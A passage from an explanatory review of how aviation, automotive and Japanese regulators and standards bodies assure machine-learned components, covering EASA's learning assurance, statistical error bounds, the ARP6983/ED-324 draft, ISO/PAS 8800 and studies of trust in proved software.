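EASA's approach, which it calls "learning assurance", is a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in the way a model learns. The agency's March 2024 concept paper sets out the objectives for developers who want approval.

Much of the evidence is about process. Developers must plan the work, record where the data came from, check the labels, track every version and be able to repeat the training. They must also confirm that the model won't keep learning in service.

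The central evidence about performance is statistical. Developers must measure the model on independent test data and give a bound on how much worse it could do in operation than in development. EASA gives an example from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of training records and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. With d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap could be as much as 55 percentage points. Bringing it down to one point would take about 124 million records. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set for now. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test records are enough for a one-point bound, however complicated the model is.

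Proof plays a small role. EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but so far "limited to local evaluations". It expects developers to need them, or something similar, to show that a trained model keeps its important properties when it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA also wants an analysis of algorithmic stability. A proof could supply that for an algorithm like ridge regression, but Kim and Barber's theorem limits what experiments alone can show about stability.

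*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators still don't tell developers which tools and methods would meet the objectives. The objectives aren't final either. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new version of the concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Both documents were still proposals when EASA (2026) described them to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September.

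### The joint aviation standard

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a standard for learned components, designated ARP6983 and ED-324. Their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

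The first edition will cover only models trained on labelled examples that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C, so it excludes any learned component whose failure could be catastrophic. Like EASA, the committee wants a controlled process for data, training and verification. The evidence about the model is mainly statistical, because the committee treats safety in machine learning as performance that meets set thresholds. Deductive evidence can be used for the ordinary software around the model, where DO-178C and its supplements still apply.

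Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to the draft's emphasis on process. It would rather see evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The objection is strong because trust in a careful process depends on similar processes having worked before, and learned aircraft components have a very short record.

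The FAA is building up that record one case at a time. Collins used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough for approval at level D. The case was favourable because pilots can ignore the advice. The older algorithm could also, in principle, supply the right answer for any number of test cases, whereas no similar algorithm exists for recognising pedestrians.

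### Road vehicles and Japan's guideline

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a specification for safety-related car systems that use AI. Carmakers have to build an assurance argument, a structured case that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The argument is laid out like a proof, with claims that rest on other claims, but people have to judge whether each step is convincing, and many of the premises are test results. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026.

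*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a model that recognises stop signs. The safety analysis starts from the number of missed signs acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving. The engineers use this number to derive a requirement that the model detect a stop sign in 95% of camera frames where one is within 80 metres. Process evidence includes records of how they chose and checked the data.

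The 95% figure is statistical, and its implications for safety depend on whether errors in successive frames are independent. If they are, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row is about one in 10 trillion. But if a branch covers the sign in one frame, it probably covers it in the next. If every sign appeared in the same number of frames, a model could meet the requirement by detecting 95% of signs in every frame and the other 5% in none, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. The engineers therefore also need evidence about how often the model misses a sign throughout the car's approach.

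Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) first published its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in 2020. The guideline is voluntary and isn't limited to one industry. It connects qualities users care about, such as safety and fairness, to ones developers can work on directly, such as how well the data cover the expected cases and how stable the trained model is. Most of the resulting evidence describes the development process or comes from tests. A certificate of local robustness could add proof of stability, but only for inputs near the ones checked.

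### Whether people trust proved software more

Regulators accept unproved written software at level A, while the draft standard for learned components stops at level C, so their decisions don't show a simple preference for proof. The difference seems to depend on whether people can read the design and trace it to requirements, and on decades of experience with written software.

In a study published in 2020, Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 professionals and found that many intended to use formal methods more than before, despite considering them hard to use. This suggests that engineers think proof is useful. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often lost confidence in it, even after seeing it do better than a human forecaster. The errors people saw seemed to affect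 their confidence more than the algorithm's overall record did.

Neither study compared trust in a proved program with trust in an unproved one that behaved the same way, so neither shows that a proof makes people trust software more.

More trust isn't always better. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system's output too much or too little. A nurse who hears that dosing software is "verified" might stop questioning the doses it gives.
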